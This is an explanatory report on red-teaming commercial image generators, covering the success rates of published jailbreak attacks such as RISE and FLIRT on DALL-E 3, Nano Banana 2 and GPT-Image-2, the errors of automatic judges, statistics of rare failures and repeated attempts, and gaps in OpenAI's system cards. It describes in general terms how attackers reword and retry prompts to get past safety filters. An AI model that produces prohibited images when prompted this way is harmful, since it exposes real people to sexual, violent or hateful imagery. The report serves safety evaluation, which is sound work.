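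Some low results occurred because the attacks failed, not because of judge errors. Three other methods, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on open-weight models, close to their published rates. On DALL-E 3, all three had a 0% success rate, even according to their own judges.

Some of these failures may reflect changes to DALL-E 3 since the original studies, and others may reflect imperfect copies. The researchers, who call their reproductions "best effort," had no usable code or data for FGPI, rebuilt MACPrompt from its published description, and replaced prompts or language models in several methods. They also counted borderline pictures as failures, which earlier researchers did not necessarily do. The near-zero results are good evidence that the published rates do not describe how often these methods produce explicit violations on current products, but weaker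 evidence about what the original researchers would have found at the time with a better judge.

Ready-made attacks did not do much better. The team tried 2,048 published prompts from another method, DREAM, whose developers had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5. As scored by Gemini, 0.8% worked on DALL-E 3 and none worked on GPT-Image-2. A company that tests a new model only with old prompts could easily overestimate its safety.

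Filter settings made a large difference too. On the local test system, the curiosity-driven attacker trained against a lenient moderation setting succeeded 13.0% of the time. When the researchers made the filter much stricter and changed nothing else, the attacker's success rate fell to zero. Training a similar attacker against the strict filter was difficult because it had almost no successes to learn from. The researchers designed RISE for this situation, and it averaged a 4.75% success rate over three runs against the same filter, as scored by Gemini.

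### How often RISE produced nudity

RISE ran an automated search using 2,500 picture requests on each product, and a final stage then used another 1,500 to exploit what the search had found. RISE made three requests with each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if at least one picture was a violation.

| Product, final stage | Prompts successful according to Gemini | Prompts with a human-confirmed violation | Approximate confirmed successes |
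|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 24.44% | 13.33% | 67 of 500 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.80% | 9.47% | 47 of 500 |
| GPT-Image-2, default setting | 5.06% | 3.27% | 16 of 500 |

The last column is calculated from the number of requests. At three requests per prompt, 1,500 requests cover about 500 prompts, and 3.27% of 500 is about 16. Those prompts produced between 16 and about 49 violating pictures, so between 1.1% and 3.3% of the 1,500 requests led to a confirmed violation.

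Human reviewers rejected roughly 35% to 45% of the successes that Gemini had flagged. The confirmed rates may still be too low, because the reviewers appear to have checked only the pictures Gemini flagged and would not have seen the violations it missed. The researchers published no margins of error for the commercial products. With only about 16 successes on GPT-Image-2, a second run could give a noticeably different rate.

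These rates apply to an attacker who has already sent 2,500 requests looking for weaknesses. During the search, the confirmed rates were lower, at 5.16% for DALL-E 3, 5.72% for Nano Banana 2 and 1.52% for GPT-Image-2. On Leonardo.ai, the search alone succeeded with 40.1% of prompts.

GPT-Image-2 resisted this attack better than the other products, but its result applies only to the default moderation setting, and API customers can select a much more permissive one. The comparison also covers only female nudity generated from written prompts. The researchers chose this category because every product prohibited it and reviewers could recognize it fairly reliably. They did not test whether the products would undress a real person in an uploaded photo, which is the more direct route to non-consensual intimate imagery.

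### Violence, hate and self-harm

For four other categories, Gemini often flagged too many pictures for people to review them all. The researchers had people label a sample to estimate Gemini's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, and multiplied the success rate based on Gemini's labels by that precision. On Nano Banana 2, for example, Gemini counted 54.9% of the graphic-violence prompts as successful, but only 38% of its flags in the sample were correct, so the adjusted rate was 20.9%.

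| Category | DALL-E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2, default | Reviewer agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% | 0.38 |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% | 0.37 |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% | 0.24 |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% | 0.34 |

The kappa values come from DALL-E 3 pictures, and people confirmed the 0.9% figure directly. Several of the other rates are much higher than those for nudity. GPT-Image-2's adjusted rate for hate was more than nine times its nudity rate, and Nano Banana 2's for self-injury was about five times its nudity rate, so testing only for nudity would have been misleading about both products.

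The exact figures are less reliable than the nudity results because the reviewers often disagreed about what counted as a violation. A red liquid might look like blood to one reviewer and paint to another, depending on the objects around it. Each company's policy may also allow some pictures that the team counted as violations. For the two newer products, each hate and suicide test used just 60 pictures, labeled by one person.

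The adjustment is also approximate because precision is measured per picture, while the success rate is measured per prompt, with three attempts each. If half of Gemini's flags are correct and its errors are independent, a prompt with two flagged pictures has a 75% chance of having produced at least one real violation, so multiplying by 50% would undercount such prompts.

The table also isn't a fair ranking of the products. The researchers used a different language model to write the self-injury and violence prompts for DALL-E 3, because their usual one produced too few successes. They also stopped the hate and suicide tests on DALL-E 3 early because they were succeeding so easily.

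### Why random errors are less of a problem than predictable ones

The 2023 experiments on Stable Diffusion used two of the judges that did poorly here, NudeNet and Q16. Mehrabi and colleagues tested whether classifier mistakes could have affected FLIRT, their automated attack. They randomly reversed 5%, 10% and 20% of the classifiers' decisions and ran the attack again. Its scoring version still succeeded 89.0%, 87.9% and 77.6% of the time, respectively, and remained more successful than the alternatives.

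This test shows that FLIRT can tolerate random errors, but a real classifier's errors follow patterns. If a classifier wrongly flags a random 20% of harmless pictures, an attacker cannot learn to produce more of these errors, because no kind of picture makes them more likely. But if the classifier always mistakes red paint for blood, an attacker rewarded for every flag can learn to make pictures of red paint and reach a success rate near 100% without producing any violence. The curiosity-driven method's fall from 100% to 0% shows how large this effect can be.

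FLIRT, which searched for high scores from NudeNet and Q16, was exposed to the same risk. Of 130 pictures from attempts to get graphic violence from DALL-E 3, Q16 flagged all 25 that the White Circle reviewers considered violations, but also about 79 that they did not. A search guided by Q16 could easily drift toward pictures of the second kind.

It is unknown how much this inflated FLIRT's results. Some results that White Circle counted as false alarms would have been successes under FLIRT's broader definition of unsafe. Classifiers also tend to do better when violations are common and obvious, as they probably were on the less protected Stable Diffusion. Human reviewers would have to check a sample of FLIRT's pictures to estimate what share a company would prohibit.

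### Press reports and company responses

News reports presented the findings more dramatically. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) said the technique worked "with relative consistency" and suggested that even moderately determined users could get past the safeguards. But on GPT-Image-2, about 97% of the prompts failed to produce confirmed nudity in three tries, even after a long automated search.

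How easy the model is to trick depends on the attacker. At a success rate of 3.27%, someone who already had RISE's results and wanted only one picture would need about 31 prompts on average, which is little work with a script. Someone starting from nothing would first have to repeat the search without the successful prompts or the methods behind them, which the researchers withheld. The headline reasonably describes what a skilled attacker can eventually do, but it exaggerates how reliably the attack works.

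Kern (2026) said in the Swiss news report *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that newer models may be even more vulnerable to producing prohibited nude pictures. RISE's nudity results for OpenAI's models suggest the opposite, with a confirmed rate of 13.33% on DALL-E 3 and 3.27% on GPT-Image-2. The newer products had higher rates for self-injury and graphic violence, but the change of language model makes that comparison uncertain.

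Neither OpenAI nor Google had explained how it would respond to the findings when gen-ai.news published its report on October 14. OpenAI had already launched a successor to GPT-Image-2 on September 8, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). OpenAI says the successor's safeguards have the same foundations as those of Images 2.0, with some additions. RISE's 3.27% therefore does not measure the newer product, though the shared foundations are a good reason to repeat the test on it.

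In June 2026, OpenAI responded to a separate finding by the British security company Mindgard, which had manipulated ChatGPT into making violent and sexually explicit pictures. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced new measures to block the requests, but the researchers said that small changes to the prompts still worked.

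### Higher rates in other recent tests

Researchers have reported much higher success rates for other attacks on commercial products. Choi and Seo (2026) wrote 240 prompts for politically sensitive pictures involving 36 public figures and tried them on OpenAI's GPT image models. The models blocked every prompt in its original form, but the researchers' attack succeeded up to 86% of the time. Their proposed defense lowered the rate to 11%.

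*When the Prompt Becomes Visual* examines image editing, where an attacker can use the uploaded picture as well as the written request. Its attack succeeded up to 80.9% of the time on Google's Nano Banana Pro and 70.1% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. Commercial systems rejected most of the harmful requests when the researchers wrote them as text, so testing only written prompts would have missed the weakness.

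These rates are compatible with RISE's 3% to 13% because the researchers tested different models, with different kinds of pictures and different definitions of success, and an "up to" figure gives only the most successful result. A fake photo of a politician may also get past an output classifier more easily than nudity would. The image-editing study used AI models as judges, so its figures could be too high or too low in the same ways as the older nudity results. Having people label a sample of pictures from each product would show how much of the difference comes from the judges and how much from weaker protection.

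## What a finite number of tests can establish

Even a perfect judge can only score pictures that someone has already made. One prohibited picture disproves the claim that a system never fails, but no number of clean results can prove it, because the next request might produce a prohibited picture. Clean results can only set a plausible upper limit on the failure rate, and only for requests like those in the test.

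### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of all requests, and a tester picks *n* requests at random. Each request passes with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that they all pass is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance, solve

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05*, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. The equation then becomes *n × p ≈ 3*, or

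*p ≈ 3/n*.

A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower.

On a large service, even a low limit allows many failures. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's products. The table applies the rule to that volume.

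| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Prohibited pictures per week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 12 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 120,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 4,000 |

The number of failures also rises with use. In September 2026 OpenAI reported more than 3 billion images a week, so growth since then could have increased failures by as much as a third even if the failure rate stayed the same.

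Generating 3 million test pictures is feasible for a large company, but checking them is harder. At five seconds per picture, one person would need more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. An automatic judge is faster but misses some violations. If it catches a share *r* of violations and flags none of *n* pictures, the limit rises to about 3/(*r* × *n*). With a judge that catches 70%, the limit after 10,000 pictures without a flag is still 1.7 million prohibited pictures a week. With NudeNet, which caught 8% of the violations in one set of DALL-E 3 pictures, it is 15 million.

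When a test does find failures, the tester can estimate the failure rate directly, but a precise estimate takes many tests if failures are rare. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate, is *√(p(1 − p)/n)*, where *p* is the true rate and *n* is the number of tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million tests.

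### Tests that do not resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the tester draws requests at random from the use the limit is meant to describe. Developers more often write a list of difficult prompts. A run with no failures on such a list is encouraging for the kinds of harm it includes, but it sets no limit for anything the list leaves out. For example, ten thousand written prompts tested without a failure set no limit for edits to uploaded photos.

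The tests must also be independent. Making ten pictures from each of 1,000 prompts produces 10,000 results, but pictures from the same prompt tend to pass or fail together. In the extreme case where each prompt always passes or always fails, the extra pictures add no information, so there are only 1,000 useful tests and the limit is 0.3% instead of 0.03%.

Failures can also cluster around a few unusual inputs. Kim and colleagues gave three language models arithmetic word problems, each in about 100,000 versions with different names and numbers. On one problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Single values also accounted for 81% and 86% of the other two models' failures on particular problems.

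Arithmetic is very different from image safety, but clusters of this kind would be easy to miss in any system. Suppose one request in 100,000 concerns a subject that always gets past the safeguards. A random sample of 10,000 requests would miss that subject about 90% of the time. A service producing 4 billion pictures a week would make 40,000 prohibited ones each week. Rerunning a fixed list of test requests that omits the subject would never reveal the problem.

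### People who keep trying

Attackers violate the assumption that requests are random, because they choose requests they expect to get past the safety feature and learn from each refusal. In the FLIRT experiments, an attacker of this kind raised the share of flagged pictures from 9% to 41%, even with the safety feature at full strength. Attackers can also share a successful method, so other people start with a high success rate.

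They can simply retry, too. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*.

| Chance of success per try | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 690 | about 3,000 |
| 0.03% | about 2,300 | about 10,000 |

If a system blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker therefore has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries. The last row uses the upper limit on the failure rate after 10,000 tests with no failures. At that rate, an attacker would need about 10,000 tries to have a 95% chance of success. The number of tries matches the number of tests because both come from the same equation.

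Account monitoring can reduce *k*, the number of attempts. If a developer suspends an account after 20 attempts, a person with a 1% chance of success per attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. But 15 people, or one person with 15 accounts, can still make 300 attempts.

The formula also assumes that the safeguards are equally likely to fail on every attempt. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that they fail 1% of the time on every request, or that they always fail on 1% of requests and never on the rest. In the first case, an attacker who repeats any request 300 times will probably succeed. In the second, repeating a blocked request never works, so the attacker must find a different one. A tester who makes only one picture per prompt cannot distinguish between the two cases.

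*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repeating requests to five small language models. The researchers used 313 harmful requests, none disguised to get around the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers collected 10,000 randomly varied answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

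Some of that increase may come from the automatic judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a batch of that size. Still, repetition could change which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B after a few tries, but more after 1,000 tries per request.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. The researchers had another AI model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to evade the safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, the most effective rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%. A very low failure rate for one wording of a request is therefore poor evidence of how the model will respond to the next wording a user might try.

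### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Since nobody can run billions of tests before release, researchers have looked for ways to predict rare failures from smaller samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a team mostly from Anthropic, use the fact that a request can pass a test and still have a measurable chance of failing. Their method has four steps:

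1. Estimate the probability *p* that each test request produces the prohibited answer.
2. Convert each probability to a score, *−ln(−ln p)*, which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare a request with that score is.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 typically has a 0.01% chance of failing, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Extending the line gives 10% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 32% for the riskiest in 100,000. The developer could run all 1,000 test requests once without seeing a failure, yet still forecast that wider use is likely to include a request that fails about one time in three.

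In tests on Claude language models, the method used 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to predict the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give false reassurance. The method underestimated the worst request's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

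Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all requests. If the requests have failure probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on up to *pₙ*, that chance is

*1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)*.

This is the repeated-attempts formula with a different probability for each request. The total can be close to 100% even when each probability is small. Forecasts of this total from 1,000 test requests were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, so they are more useful for warning that a problem may appear than for predicting how often it will.

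Several limits matter for image models. Most of the experiments measured the probability that a language model would write one particular harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate from the model's word probabilities. An image tester would usually have to make many pictures from each request and judge them all. The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test, whereas going from 1,000 tests to 4 billion pictures is a 4-million-fold jump. Jones and colleagues think longer forecasts should work, but they did not test any. They also assumed that later requests would resemble the test requests and that attackers would not adapt, so the method can predict the effect of more use but not of more skillful attackers.

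Another approach, importance sampling, makes failures more common during the test and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Angell and colleagues altered each language model to make harmful answers more likely. If the altered model was 100 times as likely as the original to write a given harmful answer, that answer counted as one hundredth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a failure rate of about one in 10,000. Kim and colleagues instead concentrated their tests on the inputs most likely to cause failures, and needed up to 156 times fewer tests.

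The correction works only if the altered sampling covers the ways the original system fails. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how the estimate can become wildly unstable or collapse if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original does produce. An image model altered to produce more nudity, for example, might reveal little about violence. Angell and colleagues' method also requires access to the model's files, so a developer could use it before a hosted release but an outside customer could not.

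### What reviews of red teaming have found

Red teaming also concentrates on likely failures, but its results cannot be converted into a failure rate for the public because nobody knows how much more often a skilled tester's requests cause failures than ordinary requests do. In its 2024 submission to the US standards agency, OpenAI described red-team findings as possible "seeds" for a more thorough evaluation. Testers can generate many variations of a problem that the red team found, have experts label the results, and use the labeled set to measure later models.

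In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six publicly reported exercises, most of them run by AI companies on their own language models. Every exercise found harmful behavior, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The companies may still have acted on the results by fixing the problems, and a company that cancels a product has less reason to publish its tests. But the reviewers often could not tell whether fixes had worked, because developers gave few details and followed no common reporting standard. The full set of attacks, 38,961 in all, was published for only one exercise.

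The testers' findings depended partly on how much time they had. Crowdworkers, who typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, often returned to the same kinds of harm because they were easy to produce, so harder-to-reach problems could go untested. Expert teams had more time, and two of the exercises continued for six or seven months before release. The testers' independence also mattered. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests, while an outside team may recommend it but lack the power to enforce it.

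They also surveyed 104 research papers and divided the harms into those whose definition and seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and those that people agree are unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information. Sixty-nine papers studied only disputed harms, and 19 studied only agreed ones. Among image harms, much violent imagery is in the disputed group and CSAM is in the agreed group. A large number of tests can therefore leave the most serious harms almost unexamined.

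Feffer and colleagues conclude that red teaming is valuable, but that presenting it as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater." Later work supports much of this criticism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that red teams, unlike fixed tests, can adapt to the system they are testing, but that they may miss important classes of risk. A red team's results can also change with its membership, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) adds that in-house teams may rely on the developer's categories of harm and overlook those that users would name, which is one argument for involving the public.

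Practitioners have acknowledged some of these problems. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers describe "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current methods and recommend realistic attacks on complete products as well as models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the field focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models and that red teaming should be a small part of a larger set of tools.

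### What a test report can reasonably establish

Feffer and colleagues want every red-teaming report to state the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests the system underwent. Their questions for testers also include what level of risk is acceptable. Answering that before testing makes it harder for a developer to adjust the standard to fit the result. For an image model, a report meant to inform a release decision can go further and establish six things.

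A test report should identify the harms, users, languages, types of request and product features that the tests covered, and name any important gaps. The statistical limits apply only to what the testers sampled. A developer who knows that nobody has tested photo editing can launch without that feature or delay the launch. If the report gives only an overall failure rate, readers may assume that the rate applies to everything the product does.

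Who could cause a failure depends on how much effort it takes. A report should give the number of attempts, including unsuccessful ones, and the time, skill, accounts and computing power used. It should also report the effort needed to find a method separately from the effort needed to reuse it. Anyone who obtained RISE's results, for example, could skip its 2,500-request search. Once someone shares a method that is easy to copy, the difficulty of finding it offers little protection. The number of attempts also helps a developer decide whether account monitoring is enough or whether the model or its filters must change.

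Failure rates also need to be broken down by severity. A hundred borderline pictures of fictional violence and a hundred sexual pictures of real children produce the same rate, but it would not be sensible to treat them alike when deciding whether to release. Even one failure in the worst categories may justify a delay, particularly if the developer cannot explain it. For milder categories, a developer might accept a low rate and correct problems as users report them.

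Readers need to know whether people checked the automatic judge's decisions, how often those reviewers agreed with one another, and how many violations the judge missed. The reviewers should examine a random sample of the pictures the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Without that check, a developer might delay a safe product because of false alarms or release an unsafe one because the judge missed violations.

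To show that a developer has fixed a problem, testers need to make many new attempts as well as rerun the original prompts. If an attack worked 2% of the time before a fix, 50 retries without a success are weak evidence that the fix worked, because the unrepaired system would have blocked all 50 with a probability of 36%. About 150 such retries would reduce that chance to 5%. The testers should also vary their methods. OpenAI says that in joint work on safeguards against biological misuse, the UK AI Security Institute probed prototype systems, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tested again. Later changes to the model or filters can undo a fix, so the report should state which version the testers used.

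Finally, the report should show how many harmless requests the safeguards blocked, using the same version and settings as the tests for harmful pictures, because a system that refuses everything would pass any test for prohibited images. OpenAI measured a 0.7% rate of wrongful refusals for its 4o image generator on realistic prompts. Even at that rate, a service would refuse 28 million of every 4 billion harmless requests. A developer deciding whether to tighten a filter before release needs to know how many prohibited pictures the change would prevent and how many legitimate ones it would block.

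## What developers test before release, and what they may not test

Most public information about testing before release comes from developers themselves, in documents called system cards or model cards. OpenAI's cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 report how often the safeguards let prohibited pictures through. Neither card gives a failure rate for CSAM, the most serious category. The obvious way to measure that rate is to ask the model to produce CSAM, which is illegal in many places.

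### From a waiting list to frequent releases

OpenAI set an early example of staged release with DALL-E 2. In April 2022 it admitted a small group of users and put everyone else on a waiting list. It let more people in over the following months and opened the service to everyone in September.

Developers now add new versions to services that many people already use. OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026, Images 2.5 in September and Images 2.6 eight weeks later. A developer can still release an update to a small share of users first. But when people make 4 billion pictures a week, even 1% of that use is 40 million pictures, enough to reveal rare failures and to do a lot of harm.

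Each version needs its own tests. OpenAI added animated GIFs and new developer controls in Images 2.6, and tests of Images 2.5 could not have covered them. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for Images 2.6, which covers its capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance.

### How OpenAI tested Images 2.5

The safeguards for Images 2.5 check the request, any uploaded photos and the finished picture. OpenAI also lists a check that considers an uploaded photo and the request together, which it did not list for Images 2.0. An ordinary portrait and an ordinary-sounding instruction can together produce a malicious edit.

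OpenAI tested the complete system and sorted the results into safe pictures, blocked requests and unsafe pictures that a user would have seen. The table shows the results for the product's two models, Sunburst and Flare, and for Images 2.0 on the same test.

| Category | Sunburst, safe picture | Sunburst, blocked | Sunburst, unsafe picture shown | Flare, unsafe picture shown | Images 2.0, unsafe picture shown |
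|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
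| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

The safeguards blocked a much larger share of prompts in some categories than in others. Only about a tenth of the sexual prompts led to a safe picture, but the filters stopped all but about one in 170 of the rest. Prompts about wrongdoing usually led to safe pictures, but when they did not, the filters missed more than one in five. The true miss rates may be higher, because some of the blocked requests might have produced harmless pictures.

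OpenAI gives these results as percentages, which are consistent with a set of 3,112 prompts, the number it used to test Images 2.0 in April. If it used that many here, Sunburst showed 34 unsafe pictures, Flare 44 and Images 2.0 51. OpenAI found that none of these differences was statistically significant. It used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes, to check whether those prompts favored one model by more than chance would explain.

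The models failed on 34 and 51 prompts, and that difference can fall short of significance only if they shared no more than about ten failures. Most of Sunburst's failures were therefore on prompts that Images 2.0 had handled safely. A developer who retested only the old version's failures would have missed them.

The results for single categories are even less certain. Extremism has a failure rate of 0.00%, but the percentages in that row suggest a set of only 39 prompts, so the 2.56% for Images 2.0 would be one picture. A true failure rate of about 7% could still produce no failures in 39 tests. OpenAI warns that sample sizes vary by category, that the automatic labels may contain errors, and that the findings apply only to this fixed set of prompts and the versions tested.

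### Why the published rates are hard to compare

OpenAI reported a failure rate for Images 2.0 of 0.9% in April and 1.64% in September, without explaining the change. It may have changed the prompts, the judge or the definition of a failure. Comparing the April figure with Sunburst's 1.09% would suggest that the newer model is less safe, but in the September card, which reports results for both versions on the same test, the newer model appears slightly safer. It is therefore good practice to rerun the old version when testing a new one.

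The April card also shows that a good overall result can hide weaker filters. Images 2.0's "thinking" mode produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once, producing 6,944 pictures in total. The filters missed 12.5% of violations in that mode, compared with 3.9% in standard mode. The share of all pictures that were unsafe and passed the filters was still almost the same, at 0.8% and 0.9%, because thinking mode made unsafe pictures less often. An attacker who got around the mode's training would face filters that missed violations about three times as often as in standard mode.

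Outside tests produced much higher rates in some categories. White Circle's RISE attack had an adjusted success rate of 31.0% for hate on GPT-Image-2, the model behind Images 2.0, compared with 0.36% in OpenAI's tests. For graphic violence, the rates were 19.1% for RISE and 1.93% for OpenAI. The rates for sexual content were much closer. 3.27% of RISE's prompts produced nudity, and 2.07% of OpenAI's prompts produced a sexual violation.

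RISE had three tries per prompt, but that could raise a rate of 0.36% only to about 1.1%, so most of the gap in hate must have another cause. White Circle's reviewers applied their own definition of hate and often disagreed with one another, and OpenAI allows hateful symbols in some contexts. The attacker may also have found better prompts. Almost 83% of OpenAI's hate prompts led Images 2.0 to make a safe picture, which suggests many were not very difficult. Scoring both sets of pictures under the same rules would help separate these explanations.

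### What the cards leave out

| | Images 2.0 card | Images 2.5 card |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | AI grader, consensus of ten judgments | Automatic policy labels |
| Unsafe pictures that got through | 0.9% standard, 0.8% thinking | 1.09% Sunburst, 1.41% Flare |
| Results by category | None | Nine categories |
| Previous version on the same test | None | Images 2.0, 1.64% |
| Outside testers | A bioweapons expert | None mentioned |
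| Attacker that learns from each attempt | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Wrongful refusals | Not reported | Not reported |
| Highest failure rate acceptable for release | Not stated | Not stated |

The missing figure for wrongful refusals is a step backward, because OpenAI published one for its 4o image generator in 2025.

The categories also make it hard to assess some of the most important harms. OpenAI puts fabricated or compromising depictions of real people under "other," together with religious satire, attempts to bypass the safeguards and requests that include an uploaded image. Sunburst's failure rate of 1.64% is for that whole category, so readers can't tell from it how often the model would undress someone in an uploaded photo. OpenAI says it runs several evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors, but the card doesn't include their results.

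Some protection against deceptive pictures comes after generation. OpenAI attaches a record of origin to its pictures using C2PA, an industry standard, and in Images 2.5 it added SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These marks can help people establish that a supposed news photo is AI-generated. The card does not report how well they survive editing. They also do not protect the subject of a sexual image, who is harmed even if everyone knows it is fake.

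The cards do refer to thresholds for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability level called High. To test Images 2.0, OpenAI asked it for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make a dangerous substance. A bioweapons expert reviewed the pictures and in a few cases judged them accurate enough to help. OpenAI then released the product with safeguards suited to a High-capability model, including a monitor that it tested on 772 relevant pictures. It says only that the monitor's precision and recall are comparable to those of its text systems.

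For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests written for language models. The image model had to write its reasoning and final answer inside a picture, and OpenAI graded the answer. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the High level in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. In these two areas, a test result leads to a defined response. For sexual, violent and hateful pictures, readers learn the failure rate but not what rate would have delayed the release.

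### Why developers cannot simply test for CSAM

Developers normally test whether a model can make a prohibited image by trying to make one. But trying to generate CSAM is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the person's purpose and whether or not the attempt succeeds, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026). The law forced the researchers, who came from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, "to throw out the entire toolkit," Suriyakumar says in the WebWire press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*.

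To address this problem, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill in November 2025 that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to test models for this capability. Authorized testers could measure a failure rate directly, which would give a developer firmer evidence before release than any indirect method. They might also create new abuse images in the process, so they would need strict rules for handling the images and support for the people who had to look at them. UK permission would not protect a tester from prosecution in the United States, so it would be of limited use to an American company whose testers work there.

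Without such permission, developers can test parts of the system separately. They can send written requests to a prompt filter while it is disconnected from the image model, so no request can produce a picture. They can test an output classifier on material from past cases, if an organization that lawfully holds it gives them access. The image model is the hardest part to test. Creţu and colleagues used children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for CSAM, but a stand-in can only suggest how the model would respond to a request for CSAM.

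Legal limits on testing complicate the usual advice to test early. Safer by Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) recommends red-teaming sessions devoted to child safety during a model's development, because nobody can undo the creation of abuse images after release. Thorn has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells red-teaming services, but the reasoning holds regardless. However, in a country that prohibits even attempts to generate such images, testers cannot legally check whether a model will produce them by prompting it to do so.

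### An audit that produces no pictures

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose examining a model's internal calculations instead of its pictures. They focus on LoRAs (short for low-rank adaptation, the training method), which are small add-on files that specialize an open-weight model in a style, person or subject. Offenders make and exchange LoRAs to generate CSAM, sometimes of particular children. Sites such as CivitAI and Hugging Face host LoRAs for many purposes, and CivitAI users alone train hundreds of thousands of new ones in a month. The sites would need to screen these files before other people download them.

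The researchers' method, Gaussian probing, has four steps:

1. Combine the add-on with the model it modifies and feed the result random noise, without a prompt.
2. Record the activity in selected internal layers as the model processes the noise, but never convert the result into a picture.
3. Average the recordings to get a numerical profile of how the add-on changes the model's behavior.
4. Give the profile to a simple classifier that has learned from add-ons of known types.

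With *m* samples of noise and *T* processing steps for each, the profile is

*(1 / mT) × (the sum of all m × T recordings)*.

More samples make the average more stable. The noise is random and there is no prompt, so the auditor does not have to guess what a future user might ask for.

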